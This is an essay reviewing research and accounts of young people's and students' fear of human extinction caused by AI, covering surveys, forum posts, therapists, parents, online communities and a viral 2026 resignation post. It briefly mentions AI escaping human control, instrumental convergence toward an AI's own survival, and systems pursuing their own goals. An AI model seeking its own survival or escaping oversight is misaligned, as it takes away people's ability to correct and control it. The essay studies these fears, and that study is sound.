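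Computing students do express more concern when asked about specific risks. *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) surveyed 139 students, most of them graduate students at one private American university, between November 2024 and February 2025. Students rated their concern about twelve risks from 1 to 5. Those in computer science and data science were more concerned overall than the 23 students from other fields. The difference was greatest for autonomous weapons, which computer science students rated at 4.08 and students from other fields at 2.74. The list did not include extinction, and students were least concerned about its vaguest item, "general AI risks".

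The difference disappeared when Yu and colleagues described ten uses of AI, such as ranking job applicants, and let students identify the dangers themselves. Computing students saw about as much risk as the others did, and were more willing to adopt the systems. Yu and colleagues suspect that familiarity makes computing students overconfident. Computing courses may also teach students the names of the risks, so that they recognise those risks on a list and rate them highly. Either way, a high rating on such a list is weak evidence of distress, because these students were more willing to use the technology.

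A larger group of studies, most of them from 2026, compares students' "AI literacy" with their "AI anxiety", and the more literate students are usually less anxious. The studies report this as a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is negative when one score tends to fall as the other rises. *AI literacy and AI anxiety in nursing students* reports a correlation of −0.434 among 1,482 students, so literacy accounted statistically for about a fifth of the variation in anxiety. Du (2026), in *Artificial intelligence literacy, artificial intelligence anxiety, and career optimism*, found −0.321 among 453 Chinese music students. *Artificial intelligence literacy, rather than artificial intelligence anxiety* reports −0.253 among physiotherapy students, and *AI literacy is directly associated with positive attitudes* reports only −0.178 among 335 trainee teachers. *The influence of college students’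 AI literacy on perceived usefulness* reports the strongest correlation, about −0.5, which was similar for Chinese students of the humanities and of the natural sciences.

By contrast, one study, *Dynamic pathways in the development of university students' AI literacy*, found that more anxious students were also more AI-literate. It suggests this is because anxious students pay closer attention to AI's risks and limits, and learn from doing so.

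These results have little to do with fear of extinction because of how the researchers measured anxiety. The standard instrument, the Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale, has 21 statements. Eight are about learning to use AI, six are about AI replacing people's jobs, and three are about human-like machines, including "I find humanoid AI techniques/products scary" (quoted in *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates*). The remaining four come under "sociotechnical blindness", which *Born to Fear the Machine?* describes as covering malfunction, misuse and AI that escapes human oversight. A student who strongly agreed with those four and strongly disagreed with everything else would score 45 out of 147, which would count as low anxiety and is far below the average of 84 among Du's music students.

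Some researchers leave those four statements out. Sivenas (2025), in *ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education*, gave 109 Greek 16-year-olds only statements on learning and jobs, choosing them as the most relevant to the students' schooling and future careers. The students were more concerned about jobs than about learning. *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a psychiatric review, treats fear for human survival as a separate category, but the student studies didn't measure it separately.

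The literacy scores have a problem too, because students rate themselves in most of these studies. *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025) cites research in which people's ratings of their own AI knowledge were weakly related or unrelated to what they knew. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) also finds limited agreement between self-ratings and tests. A high score may therefore reflect confidence more than knowledge, and students who feel confident with AI are, unsurprisingly, less likely to agree that learning to use it makes them anxious.

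Practice may well relieve that anxiety. *Digital transformation*, a study of sports management students, found that second-years were more anxious than students in later years about learning AI and about human-like machines, and it suggests that experience with digital tools explains the difference. But it compared different students at a single point in time, so it can't show that anyone's anxiety fell. There is also little reason to expect practice to relieve existential fear, since being good with a chatbot doesn't answer the argument that a far more capable system might escape control.

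In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students, about a tenth of those contacted. They rated their familiarity with machine learning concepts, such as logistic regression, and with AI safety concepts, such as instrumental convergence. Instrumental convergence is the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same things, including their own survival. The respondents least concerned about catastrophe reported the least familiarity with the safety concepts, while the most concerned reported slightly less familiarity with machine learning.

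Field infers that explaining the concepts better would help communicate the danger, but it is just as plausible that people who are already worried go and read about safety. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme, which presumably attracts people who take the risk seriously. Still, the distinction between technical training and familiarity with safety concepts may help explain why department made no difference at Mines, since a student can finish an engineering degree without meeting any of those concepts.

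Students who learn the arguments for existential risk aren't always persuaded. In a comment on *how my students think about ai*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, a teacher at an American state university describes a course that covered existential risk at length. It included AI 2027, a scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superhuman and may escape control. Many of the students thought it sounded like science fiction, although most were more negative than positive about AI overall. This is one teacher's impression of one course, but it is a reason to doubt that learning the argument is enough to make students afraid.

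## What do distressed young people and their clinicians describe?

A handful of first-hand accounts, and some observations by clinicians and parents, describe what it is like to dread extinction by AI and how that dread can develop, which surveys can't show. Several of the writers are, or may be, older than most students, and people who write publicly about their fear are probably more troubled by it than most who share it. Their accounts don't show how often the dread develops.

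### From fear for a job to fear of death

In 2023, a content writer with an English degree asked for help on an online forum for effective altruists. She didn't give her age, but she mentioned customising a Tumblr blog when she was 15. Tumblr opened in 2007, so she was at most about 32 and may have been much younger. She was no longer a student, but her fear began with a worry that many students share.

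After trying ChatGPT for the first time, one woman became afraid that a chatbot would take her job. Her employer called a meeting and promised that people would remain in charge of the writing, but only for the time being, which made the promise much less reassuring. She decided to learn as much about AI as she could, and later partly regretted it.

The first thing she came across was one of Hinton's media appearances, just after he had left Google. It quickly turned her fear of losing her job into a fear of dying. She had known, vaguely, that some people thought AI could end humanity, but she had assumed the danger was too distant to worry about. The change seems to have been in how soon she thought it might happen. A poll question about whether AI will destroy humanity "at some point in the future" could easily fail to detect a change like hers.

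She then looked for someone less bleak than Hinton and found a podcast interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone and later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares. Through him she discovered other equally pessimistic researchers, who at first seemed to her like a doomsday cult. She assumed that most experts held a more moderate view and spent about a month searching articles for a sentence confirming this, but found none.

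She did find some lower estimates. In a 2022 survey, the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction at around 5%, and in a forecasting tournament the superforecasters put it below 1%. The survey seemed reassuring beside the estimates of over 50% from the best-known safety researchers. But it didn't settle the matter for her. She could still easily find experienced people who were convinced that everyone would die within a few years, and as a non-expert she couldn't tell from the median whether they were wrong.

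By the time she posted, she was spending every spare moment looking up timelines and P(doom) estimates from anyone who sounded credible. She skimmed much of what she found because she couldn't follow the technical arguments. Some sources gave her three years to live, others gave her ten, and a few told her there was nothing to worry about. She compared this to getting a diagnosis from about thirty different doctors. She no longer knew what to believe, and not knowing whether AI would kill her was a large part of her distress.

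She couldn't talk about it with her friends or family, who thought the idea ridiculous. They had some reason to discount it, because she had worked herself up over other worst-case scenarios before, and she admitted that she was prone to existential anxiety and to fixating on particular subjects. She felt useless because she lacked the mathematics to work on the problem and the connections to warn people. The thought that everyone might soon be dead made it hard for her to save money, take care of her mental health or look for a job she liked. She asked the forum's members how worried they were and how they coped.

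One person who replied had a master's degree in machine learning and had been thinking about AI risk for about six years. This person thought people in AI safety were making many avoidable mistakes, and that a content writer could do some good by trying to understand the field and writing about it as she learned. This suggestion at least addressed her sense of uselessness.

In other replies, people argued about supervolcanoes. One person had pointed out that a supervolcano could also plausibly wipe out humanity, and another objected that the chance of this was well under 1 in 10,000 this century. A third argued that the two probabilities were different in kind, since we can use past eruptions to estimate how often volcanoes erupt, whereas a probability of AI doom only describes our present uncertainty, and someone else disagreed with that. The exchange probably wouldn't have calmed her, but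 it helps explain why her thirty doctors couldn't agree, because there are no past AI catastrophes to count.

### What the fear feels like

Some people describe the fear as physical. *Raised By a Doomer* (2026), a reader's essay in the politics newsletter Tangle, describes a "familiar tightness" in the throat, which the writer, who may not be young, tried to ease by putting away a phone and taking a deep breath. It was a pleasant autumn day in London, but the writer's mind was "somewhere else". Warnings about powerful AI had been filling the writer's social media feed for six months.

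The essayist and the content writer both kept reading things that frightened them, but apparently for different reasons. The essayist found some of the warnings well argued and accepted the anxiety as a consequence of staying informed about a matter of life and death. The content writer also started out looking for facts, but came to spend much of her time looking for someone who would reassure her. Someone who wanted to help might satisfy the essayist with better information, but the content writer had already found plenty of information and was still searching.

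The fear can also come from a friend. In The Point's *Dispatches from the present*, the writer describes phoning a friend who had dropped out of a medical degree to research pandemic prevention and AI. The friend said he had concluded there was roughly a 10% chance of AI driving humanity extinct in the next decade. As he described increasingly severe scenarios, the writer paced the kitchen. A forecast is easier to dismiss from a stranger than from a friend who has changed his life because of it. The pacing is a sign of alarm, but alarm during one phone call doesn't amount to AI dread.

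Bleak words are not always a sign of distress. One commenter on the forum post *Mourning a life without AI* argued that extinction within about 19 years would "literally" stop them from having a family, by which they meant raising a child from birth to 18. Someone in despair could have written that, or someone who enjoys arguing about definitions. Forum posts like this are much better evidence of what people believe than of how they feel.

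### Students who laughed at the same warnings

In January 2024, Hinton spoke by video link to "Are We Doomed?", a University of Chicago course that Rivka Galchen wrote about for The New Yorker. The several dozen undergraduates and graduate students had read about how AI could make biological weapons easier to engineer, give a few people control of surveillance, or pursue its own goals regardless of what its makers intended. Hinton was cheerful and seemed certain that things would soon go terribly wrong. He told the class that he had timed his life perfectly: "And now I'm going to die before the end."

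When someone asked Hinton how well safeguards would work, he replied, "My advice is to be seventy-six," which was his own age. The students, most of whom were born after 2000, laughed. Another student asked which careers AI would eliminate, and Hinton recommended plumbing.

The students may have been worried even though they laughed. Hinton was being funny, and people laugh at jokes about things that scare them, especially in company. The question about careers suggests that at least one student still expected to need a career, although the content writer also kept thinking about work after she began to fear for her life. Galchen wondered how, or whether, the students took in all the talk of menacing AI, dying oceans and nuclear weapons. She said her own reaction alternated between anxiety and calm, and was less intense than her feelings about her pets.

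The students also encountered the warnings in very different circumstances from the content writer. She searched the internet by herself, and although she found some lower estimates, she kept coming across people who were convinced that everyone would soon die. The students met for about three hours every Thursday, with other people who took the subject seriously and a visiting expert they could question. AI was one topic among several, alongside nuclear war, climate change, biological threats and misinformation, and the assigned works included the comedy *Dr. Strangelove* and Pixar's *Wall-E*. Company and a fixed timetable plausibly make such material easier to bear. But the students had chosen a course called "Are We Doomed?", and people who are easily overwhelmed by the subject might well have chosen something else. Some students may also have stayed calm because they didn't believe Hinton.

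Daniel Holz, the astrophysicist who teaches the course with the sociologist James Evans, told the University of Chicago Magazine that a big challenge was "to inform people without leaving them despondent". The article covered an earlier version of the course, which they taught online in the spring of 2021. For their final project, students made a "modest object" from a future world, such as a recipe for clean water. According to the magazine, the projects suggested that many of the students had come away hopeful.

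That is weak evidence of hope. Students assigned to make something for people in the future have to imagine that such people will exist, and writers for a university's own magazine have little reason to look for despair in its classrooms. The class also took place before ChatGPT existed, when fewer AI scientists were warning the public. In 2024, Holz told Galchen that his own mood had been better during the pandemic.

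Galchen spent a semester observing the course and its students, according to The New Yorker, but a classroom observer would not necessarily see how students felt when they were alone. The class shows that young people can hear a famous scientist predict the end, laugh, and ask a sensible question about jobs. Finding out whether any of them went home frightened would require comparing students' distress before and after the course.

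### What clinicians hear

The clinical publication that seems most relevant, *AI and Existential Dread* (Edgington and Nelson, 2026), is mostly about young people's sense of being replaceable. Edgington and Nelson call this dread a rising concern in paediatric psychology. They start from Erik Erikson's theory that adolescents form an identity by trying out values, goals and roles, and argue that a teenager may see no point in learning to write an essay or a song if a machine can write a better one. They also mention "the threat of non-being", one of the basic human concerns described by the psychotherapist Irvin Yalom, but do not discuss patients who expect AI to kill them.

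The three-page paper is an argument without original cases or data, and its references give it little support. Edgington and Nelson are right that teenagers routinely use tools such as ChatGPT, but they cite a 2020 article on GPT-3, an earlier language model, and a 2022 survey of teenagers' technology use that predates ChatGPT. When they recommend asking young patients open-ended questions about AI, they cite a 2019 study of digital technology and well-being. Their central claims are that some adolescents feel inadequate and irrelevant after seeing what AI can produce, and that this distress is about meaning and identity. Both claims depend on a single 2023 article whose existence and findings remain unverified. They give no source for their claim that clinicians are beginning to hear such fears from young people. Some clinicians may well be hearing them, but the paper is not good evidence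 of this and can't show how common the fears are.

Its practical advice is more useful. Edgington and Nelson point out that standard intake forms may miss worries about obsolescence or purposelessness, and the same is probably true of worries about extinction. They suggest acceptance and commitment therapy, in which patients learn to accept difficult thoughts and still act on their values. This could in principle help someone like the content writer, because she wouldn't have to work out which of thirty experts is right. They also want clinicians to explain AI's limitations and lack of consciousness. That might comfort a teenager who feels inferior to a chatbot, but it would do little for one who fears extinction, since the usual argument for catastrophe concerns future systems and doesn't require them to be conscious.

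Blashki, the Melbourne doctor whose patient said they had "AI anxiety", has found in general practice that patients' anxieties about health, the environment or technology usually ease once they become specific and the patient can act on them. So he advises people to name exactly what worries them, learn how AI is used in their own field, and replace sensationalist coverage with a few trusted sources. He also suggests supporting regulation.

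This is sensible advice for someone with a vague unease about AI, like Blashki's patient. But the content writer's worry grew worse and more specific as she read, going from a threat to her job to a threat to her life. Fewer, trusted sources might have helped her stop searching, but Hinton could reasonably have been one of them. Blashki's suggestion about regulation seems more promising for her, because it would have given her something to do that needed no mathematics.

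Blashki also noticed that fears of an AI apocalypse surface when the news is full of stories about AI behaving unpredictably. His example was Moltbook, a social network for AI agents whose strange conversations attracted wide attention early in 2026. If he is right, clinicians should have heard much more about extinction that September. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reported that Jacob Coxon's resignation post had drawn over 110 million views by September 9. Evan Hubinger, who leads an AI safety team at Anthropic, then backed Coxon publicly and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%.

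Therapists reported more anxiety about AI in the following weeks. *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (Coleman, 2026) collects their remarks from other publications. Candice Thompson, a therapist in Silicon Valley, told The New York Times that discussing fears about AI had become a regular part of her working day, including with clients outside the technology industry. She said she had "never seen an existential threat like this" in her career. Another therapist, Mark Wilkes, wrote of "techistential dread", a kind of vertigo at not knowing whether a new technology will help people or harm them.

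These are the observations of two individual therapists, and neither was speaking specifically about teenagers or students. Thompson also works in a place where many people build AI or live with someone who does. A few impressions are far too little evidence for Coleman's prediction that the number of such patients will rise exponentially.

The word "existential" is also ambiguous, because therapists use it for questions about meaning, identity and one's own death as well as for threats to humanity. Wilkes's vertigo covers missed opportunities as well as threats to "human thriving", and Thompson's clients may have been talking about their careers. A therapist whose patient reports existential dread about AI would have to ask which kind they mean.

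### Frightened parents

Some parents are now afraid for their children. In *Parents confront a new fear*, a CNN article, Shammas (2026) describes Molly Kinder, a 46-year-old mother of three in Washington, DC, who runs an organisation that studies AI's impact on jobs. One morning in September, Kinder had just hugged her four-year-old goodbye and was walking home from her children's school, scrolling through AI insiders' warnings about human extinction, when she stopped short. She already knew AI could be disruptive, but she told CNN that she "immediately reacted to it as a mother", and she cleared her schedule.

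Parents on AI risk forums had described similar feelings before that. In *Is anyone else also getting more worried about hard takeoff*, whose title refers to a very rapid jump to superintelligence, a parent of two toddlers reports a "slightly visceral sense of fear" at the pace of AI news. The parent first mentions mass unemployment, then reasons that the children could live to 110 or longer and that a dangerous leap in AI is almost certain to happen in that time. Like the content writer, this parent worries about both work and survival, but here the children's long expected lifetimes make the danger seem harder to escape.

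In *Raising children on the eve of AI*, a parent is more doubtful. Many groups in history have wrongly believed that the world was about to end, and this parent does not want to be "a crackpot" whose children grow up unprepared for a fairly normal future. The post also recalls a couple who asked their priest in the 1980s whether it was all right to have a child, given the dangers of the time. A parent who thinks this way can take the risk seriously and still make sure a child keeps up with her schoolwork.

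All three parents describe their own fear, so their accounts are not evidence that their children are afraid. But the accounts do suggest that frightened teenagers may get very different responses at home. The content writer's family thought her fear was ridiculous, whereas a parent like Kinder might share a teenager's fear.

Adults who advise parents mostly want children to feel better. Bernard and McNall (2026), in *Let's have open and intelligent conversations with our children about AI*, urge schools and parents to help children feel at ease with the technology by talking to them about it. Karnal and Kreiter (2026), in *What We Tell Our Kids About AI*, worry that people who think only about what might go wrong will stop noticing what is going right. Tveit and Valdez, in a commentary published by Community Foundations of Canada, address the difficulty more directly, warning that overstating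 the catastrophe can paralyse young people or make them stop listening, and that playing down the risks is harmful too. They offer no data on AI and young people, but the content writer's story fits their warning about playing down the risks. Her friends and family thought the idea ridiculous, which didn't calm her but left her unable to talk to them about it, so she took her questions to strangers on a forum.

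## Where online do young people meet and pass on AI doom talk?

There don't seem to be any figures for where young people most often come across doom talk about AI. It is easy to find on research-minded forums, on Reddit, on activists' Discord servers, and in jokes and comments on TikTok and X. The communities behind two of the forums ask members their age in surveys. Elsewhere, researchers mostly count posts without knowing who wrote them, and a post may not show whether its writer is a teenager or middle-aged.

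### LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum

LessWrong is a forum for people who want to reason better, and many of its posts are about AI. The Effective Altruism Forum, where the content writer asked for help, belongs to the effective altruism movement. Members of both forums write long posts and check each other's for mistakes.

LessWrong's users are fairly young, but most are older than undergraduates. In the site's 2023 user survey, 47 of the 552 people who gave their age were under 20, and another 236 were in their twenties. The median age rose from 29 that year to 31 in 2024, but only half as many people answered the second survey, so the rise may not mean much. About one in five respondents in 2024 was a student. A 2024 survey of 2,078 effective altruists also found a median age of 31, and nearly a quarter were students. The typical respondent had first become involved at 24. People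 who answer such surveys usually feel they belong to the community, so a teenager who reads a few alarming posts and never signs up wouldn't appear in them.

Some people find LessWrong without looking for anything about AI. In the site's 2024 survey, 22% of respondents said they came through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long fan fiction by Yudkowsky, more than through any other route. A 15-year-old who enjoys the story can then easily find his forecasts of extinction.

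Members earn respect on these forums mainly by arguing well and catching errors, as in the discussion of the 2024 survey. The organiser had reported that people who went to certain rationality workshops felt more comfortable using some reasoning skills. A commenter asked whether the workshops had made people comfortable or had attracted people who already were. The organiser agreed that this was a problem and promised to add a warning. Others argued about outliers and how to score forecasts.

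This habit partly protects frightened readers from bad evidence, but it doesn't make the conclusions comforting. In an informal poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, the median answer for when AGI would arrive was 2035, and the equivalent for LessWrong was 2030. The median for the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel was 2050. The definitions differ, and people with short timelines may be more likely to answer such polls. Still, a newcomer who thought the forums represented informed opinion would expect AGI much sooner than that panel does.

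Members who reply to frightened people often suggest something to do. The content writer was one example. Another is a volunteer for PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of superhuman AI, who has posted the advice they give every new volunteer. The volunteer writes that ordinary methods of dealing with anxiety and grief still work, and so does taking action, but that anyone in an acute crisis should put getting well first.

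The volunteer, who doesn't give an age, grew increasingly anxious for about a year from March 2023, and one evening broke down sobbing in the shower. Starting a local group helped. The volunteer is now anxious only about things like talking to people and preparing presentations, not about the end of the world, but still gets depressed when not taking action and still thinks it more likely than not that everyone will die soon.

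Not everyone on these forums thinks their community handles fear well. *Freaking out about x-risk doesn't help* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes people who live in a constant state of emergency, as if worrying were a way to fight the threat. According to the post, if someone tries to stop, their allies pull them back in because they mistake urgency for seriousness. This is one member's complaint, but it describes a social pressure that a survey of ages or timelines would not measure.

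### Reddit's doom boards

Reddit is made up of boards, called subreddits, where users vote posts up or down and volunteers moderate. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) describes the subreddit r/singularity as a place to discuss AI, the future of humanity and "existential transformation". There is better evidence about r/collapse, a subreddit for people who think civilisation may soon break down. It isn't mainly about AI, but it shows what can happen when strangers read about such a collapse together.

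Huang (2023), in *Seeking out Worrying Information*, interviewed 15 people from r/collapse and its companion Discord server, including three moderators. None were teenagers. Six were under 30, including two in their early twenties, and only one gave her occupation as student. The oldest was in her mid-sixties. Huang recruited volunteers, so their ages don't show the board's real age range. The interviews ended in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out. The events that had made them more worried were the pandemic, Donald Trump's election, the war in Ukraine and strange weather.

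Votes decide what most visitors to a subreddit see. r/Collapse had fewer than 50,000 subscribers in 2017 and more than 239,000 by October 2020, when Perrigo (2020) interviewed its users and moderators for *The Subreddit /r/Collapse Has Become the Doomscrolling Capital of the Internet*. Moderators said users had once mainly discussed data and hard news, but memes, alarmist headlines and polemics had become the most popular threads. One moderator, Mike Rezl, said that on any large forum "the lowest effort content wants to float to the top". He meant low effort for the reader, since a meme that takes seconds to enjoy may have taken hours to make.

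Rezl's explanation is plausible, though longtime members of almost any forum will say it was better when it was small. People can upvote a frightening headline without opening the article, while a careful post about probabilities gets votes only from those who finish it. Moderators can counter this. By the time of Huang's interviews, they were approving every post before it appeared, and one user credited the rules with the board's quality despite finding them too strict to post under.

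The moderators of r/collapse also took the risk to readers seriously. In 2020 its front page displayed a suicide hotline and a warning that too much time there "may be detrimental to your mental health". Users had set up a separate board, r/collapsesupport, for people distressed by the subject, and moderators directed commenters there if they seemed suicidal. *The Doomsday Prophets of Reddit* puts that board's membership at almost 25,000. It describes a man who told his professors and peers that he feared a collapse that would kill almost everyone. Few of them listened. He grieved for the career and children he had expected to have, stockpiled canned food, and eventually turned to Reddit.

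People like this man and the content writer can find sympathy on r/collapsesupport, but its members believe that collapse is coming. Anyone who needs good reasons to doubt it may have to look elsewhere.

### Activist Discord servers

Discord hosts group chats, called servers, where regulars can get to know one another. PauseAI does most of its coordination on one of these servers. PauseAI's *Safeguarding Protocol* has rules for participants under 18, so the group expects to have some, but the rules don't show how many there are.

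Under those rules, no adult should message a minor privately unless a parent or guardian knows, and conversations with minors should take place in public channels where possible. Moderators must pass on safeguarding concerns, including signs of distress or fear, to a designated person who can refer people to crisis lines and should check on them afterwards. These are sensible precautions against adults who might exploit teenagers, but they may also make it harder for a teenager to admit to being terrified, because others in the channel can read the conversation. Moderators also enforce a ban on calls for violence, and they warned one member about an ambiguous message months before police arrested him over an attack on Sam Altman's home, according to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026).

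On activist servers, people get credit for taking action as well as for arguing. In PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, the writer admits to feeling stressed and anxious while writing, and compares the loss of hope that can come from taking the risk seriously to a cancer diagnosis. It suggests writing a letter, going to a protest, giving money or joining PauseAI.

The same essay would be a poor choice for someone in the content writer's state. It attributes disbelief largely to denial and to people's tendency to assume that life will go on as normal. Those tendencies are real, but people can also doubt the forecasts for good reasons, as Klainerman does. A newcomer who asks whether the danger is exaggerated could come away thinking that the question is just a sign of denial. The essay also argues that a 1% chance of eight billion deaths matters as much as the certain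 death of 80 million people. By that reasoning, even a much lower estimate of the risk brings little relief. For readers who aren't moved, PauseAI suggests making the subject personal: "All the people you care about will die." That may help to recruit indifferent people, but on a server open to the public, people who are already frightened may see it too.

ControlAI, another campaign group, invites people to its Discord server to "be heard", get a daily roundup of AI news, and meet others "who truly believe in the cause". The invitation appears alongside a warning that superintelligence could cause human extinction. The daily roundup gives members regular news to worry about, and the phrase "truly believe" may put off people who are less convinced.

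The r/collapse server is more selective. New members have to tell moderators what they think about collapse and why they want to join before they can post. This gives moderators a chance to notice someone in trouble, but it may also discourage sceptics, who are most likely to disagree with the worst forecasts.

### Jokes on TikTok and X

On TikTok, people often pass on doom talk as a joke. One example is "clanker", an insult for robots from *Star Wars*. Observers disagree about what it expresses. YPulse's *Doomsday is Close at Hand for Gen Z on The Viral List* calls it a mock insult that young people use to make fun of AI, and says it is partly rooted in a real fear of robots dominating the future. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of online hostility to AI, lists it with other derogatory names, such as "AI bros" for people who promote AI and "cogsucker" for people attached to chatbots.

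A student who calls a delivery robot a clanker might be nervous about machines taking over, annoyed that it is blocking the pavement, pleased to have made a friend laugh, or all three. Mocking something frightening can also make it feel less frightening for a while. It's impossible to tell from the word alone which of these applies, and a friend who heard her say it would know far more than a researcher who found it in a database.

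Some TikTok posts about "doomsday" are about going back to school. In the trend that gave YPulse's article its title, high school and college students who were dreading the end of the summer holidays posted videos captioned "doomsday is close at hand", set to Lizzy McAlpine's song "doomsday". A researcher who searched for young people's posts containing the word would have collected complaints about 8 a.m. classes and unpleasant professors.

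Research-minded forums have their own version of this humour. When one person in the 2024 LessWrong survey gave their religion as "AI", the organiser joked about worshipping Cthulhu, H. P. Lovecraft's monstrous god, and advised against summoning anything you can't put down again. A regular would recognise this as a joke about building superintelligence. The warning behind it is serious, but we can't tell from it whether the organiser is anxious about AI.

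X, formerly Twitter, is harder to describe because the content analyses in the next part cover other platforms. It clearly matters to some people, such as the content writer, who mentioned Twitter threads among the things she had filled her head with.

### What content analyses have found

Researchers who analyse large numbers of posts and videos about AI usually find that other subjects get more attention than extinction. *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era* (2023) used software to group Reddit discussions of AI by topic. Three topics were especially common across subreddits: AI's consciousness and intelligence, OpenAI and the AI industry, and the automation of jobs. Fear of extinction wasn't one of them, though some of it may have been counted under the first, since people who discuss whether AI could become conscious may go on to discuss what it would do to us. The ten most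 common topics covered only 29% of the discussions, so fear of extinction may also have come up in the rest.

The forums and videos a study uses can determine which fears it finds. *AI as a threat?* (2025) drew on 72 Reddit forums for particular occupations, from actuaries to firefighters, covering 2009 to 2024, and found that many people worried about losing their jobs. Abdullah, in *AI And Job Futures*, analysed the sentiment of 11,708 YouTube comments to study the same worry. Both studies were about work, so their results don't show that people fear unemployment more than extinction.

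*Memes > Doom* looks more broadly at videos about AI on YouTube and TikTok. Much of the content it describes is cheerful, such as funny effects and productivity tips. The largest category of negative content was about AI ruining or co-opting art, while existential risk, data centres and job losses were somewhat less prominent. These findings are useful evidence of what people upload but much weaker evidence of how viewers feel, because people can remember a frightening video long after they have forgotten many funny ones.

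Words that sound like AI dread can mislead. *AI vs. Human Paintings?* (2024) analysed TikTok comments on AI-generated paintings and identified a topic concerning "existential fears", with "doom" among its keywords. The researchers interpreted these comments as being about AI surpassing human artists and threatening their work and creativity. In the terms used earlier, that is job-loss anxiety mixed with a fear of pointlessness.

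Comments are also hard to analyze. Researchers studied how fear spread in 229 comments on a YouTube video about whether AI can commit crimes. They excluded 56, nearly a quarter, because these were feedback on the channel, requests for other videos or only emojis. They sorted the other 173 by the stages of a moral panic, such as perceiving a threat, finding a villain and proposing solutions. Excluding the emojis was reasonable, but a frightened 14-year-old may post only a row of skulls or crying faces. Comments on a single video about crime are also too narrow a sample to show much about fear of AI in general.

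TikTok poses a further problem, which *Fear Doesn't Go Viral, It Lingers* (2026) describes in a study of alarming posts about food. The researchers could see when comments arrived, but not when TikTok had shown the video or to whom. So when a thread became active again, they couldn't tell whether worried viewers had returned or TikTok had shown the video to new ones. Anyone studying AI dread with the same kind of data would have the same problem. The difference matters because a person who keeps returning to a frightening video may be in distress, whereas a person who sees it once because an algorithm chose it may not care.

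None of these results separates young users from older ones. Schwarz and Unselt (2024), in *Rage against the machine?*, studied how YouTube videos present AI as a threat to society and noted that analyses of video platforms are rare. For now, the number of gloomy posts is weak evidence of how many people are distressed, and even weaker evidence of how many teenagers and students are.

### Comfort or alarm?

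These communities may give frightened people explanations, company and something to do, but they may also repeat the worst forecasts and reward whoever sounds most certain.

Huang's interviews mostly support the optimistic view that people find company online. All 15 interviewees wanted others who would listen to them or share their worries, and one had thought, "I can't be the only one that feels this way". Several had made real friends on the Discord server, and one had met some of his in person. Huang concludes that "doomscrolling", or compulsively reading bad news, is too dismissive a word for people who were looking for trustworthy information and trying to make sense of it together. But Huang could only recruit people who were still there, not those who had left because the board made them ill, so the interviews probably make it look less harmful than it is.

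Some evidence supports the pessimist. One regular told Perrigo that the subreddit had "definitely ratcheted up" his anxiety at times, though the wildfires near his home troubled him far more. In an experiment cited by Huang, even brief exposure to Covid-19 information on social media had negative emotional effects. Another study linked reading pandemic news on social media to more symptoms of depression and trauma, especially among people who were already vulnerable, and found no such link for traditional media. Both studies were about the pandemic rather than extinction by AI, but the content writer, who was prone to existential anxiety, sounds like the kind of reader who could be vulnerable to similar effects.

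The pessimist's account explains less well why people believe in a catastrophe. These communities may do more to sustain a fear than to start it. Huang's interviewees had usually come to expect collapse before they found the community, one of them through a degree in environmental sustainability. Regular readers did not all become certain, either. The woman in her sixties thought there was about a 5% chance that most of what people on r/collapse were saying could happen, and she read it because 5% seemed like a lot.

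Sometimes a single page both reassures readers and passes on AI doom talk. A draft on the Effective Altruism Forum, written for people who feel helpless when they first learn about extinction by AI, says that they are neither alone nor powerless, and then that AI "is on track to kill us all". Readers who already believed this might find the page heartening, but those who were still unsure would get the worst forecast along with the reassurance.

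The effect probably depends a good deal on whether a person joins in. The subreddit users Huang interviewed mostly read without posting. They took comfort in knowing that others shared their worries, but the friendships were on Discord. An Australian who used both told Perrigo that talking to like-minded people on Discord had been validating, but that a post on Reddit could destroy a reader's whole view of the world, with nothing there to help them recover. A teenager who reads AI forums without posting is in much the same position. Nobody knows they are there, so nobody can suggest a task, correct a mistaken idea or recommend a doctor. Rezl assumed that countless r/collapse readers had become depressed without the moderators ever seeing them.

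## How do videos, podcasts and viral posts spread the fear?

People can come across AI doom talk without visiting a forum. In September 2026 a single post on X carried it to television news, a celebrity gossip site and Instagram within two days, and YouTube films and podcasts had been spreading it more slowly for years. View counts roughly show how widely this material spreads, but there is almost no information about viewers' ages, and nobody seems to have measured how many were distressed.

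### Jacob Coxon's resignation post

On Tuesday, September 8, Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic after four months. He had previously worked at OpenAI, and he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026) reproduces some of the posts. In one, he predicted that AI systems could soon "hack anything". In another, he claimed that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press to sound sensible. A frightened reader who believed that would have a reason to distrust AI executives who sound calm in interviews.

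The post spread fast. On September 9, PBS News Hour reported more than 70 million views, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported over 115 million, presumably some hours later. By the following afternoon the post had passed 150 million, according to *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026). PBS's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* mistakenly reported the views as "more than 100 million people". One person can view a post several times, and a view doesn't show that anyone read to the end.

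Coxon's post got over twenty times as many views as either of the earlier resignation posts by Jan Leike and Mrinank Sharma. Lichtenberg gives 6.1 million views for Leike's post in 2024 and about 1 million for Sharma's in February 2026, but the figure for Sharma covers only the first 48 hours. The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises* reports more than 7 million views for Sharma's post.

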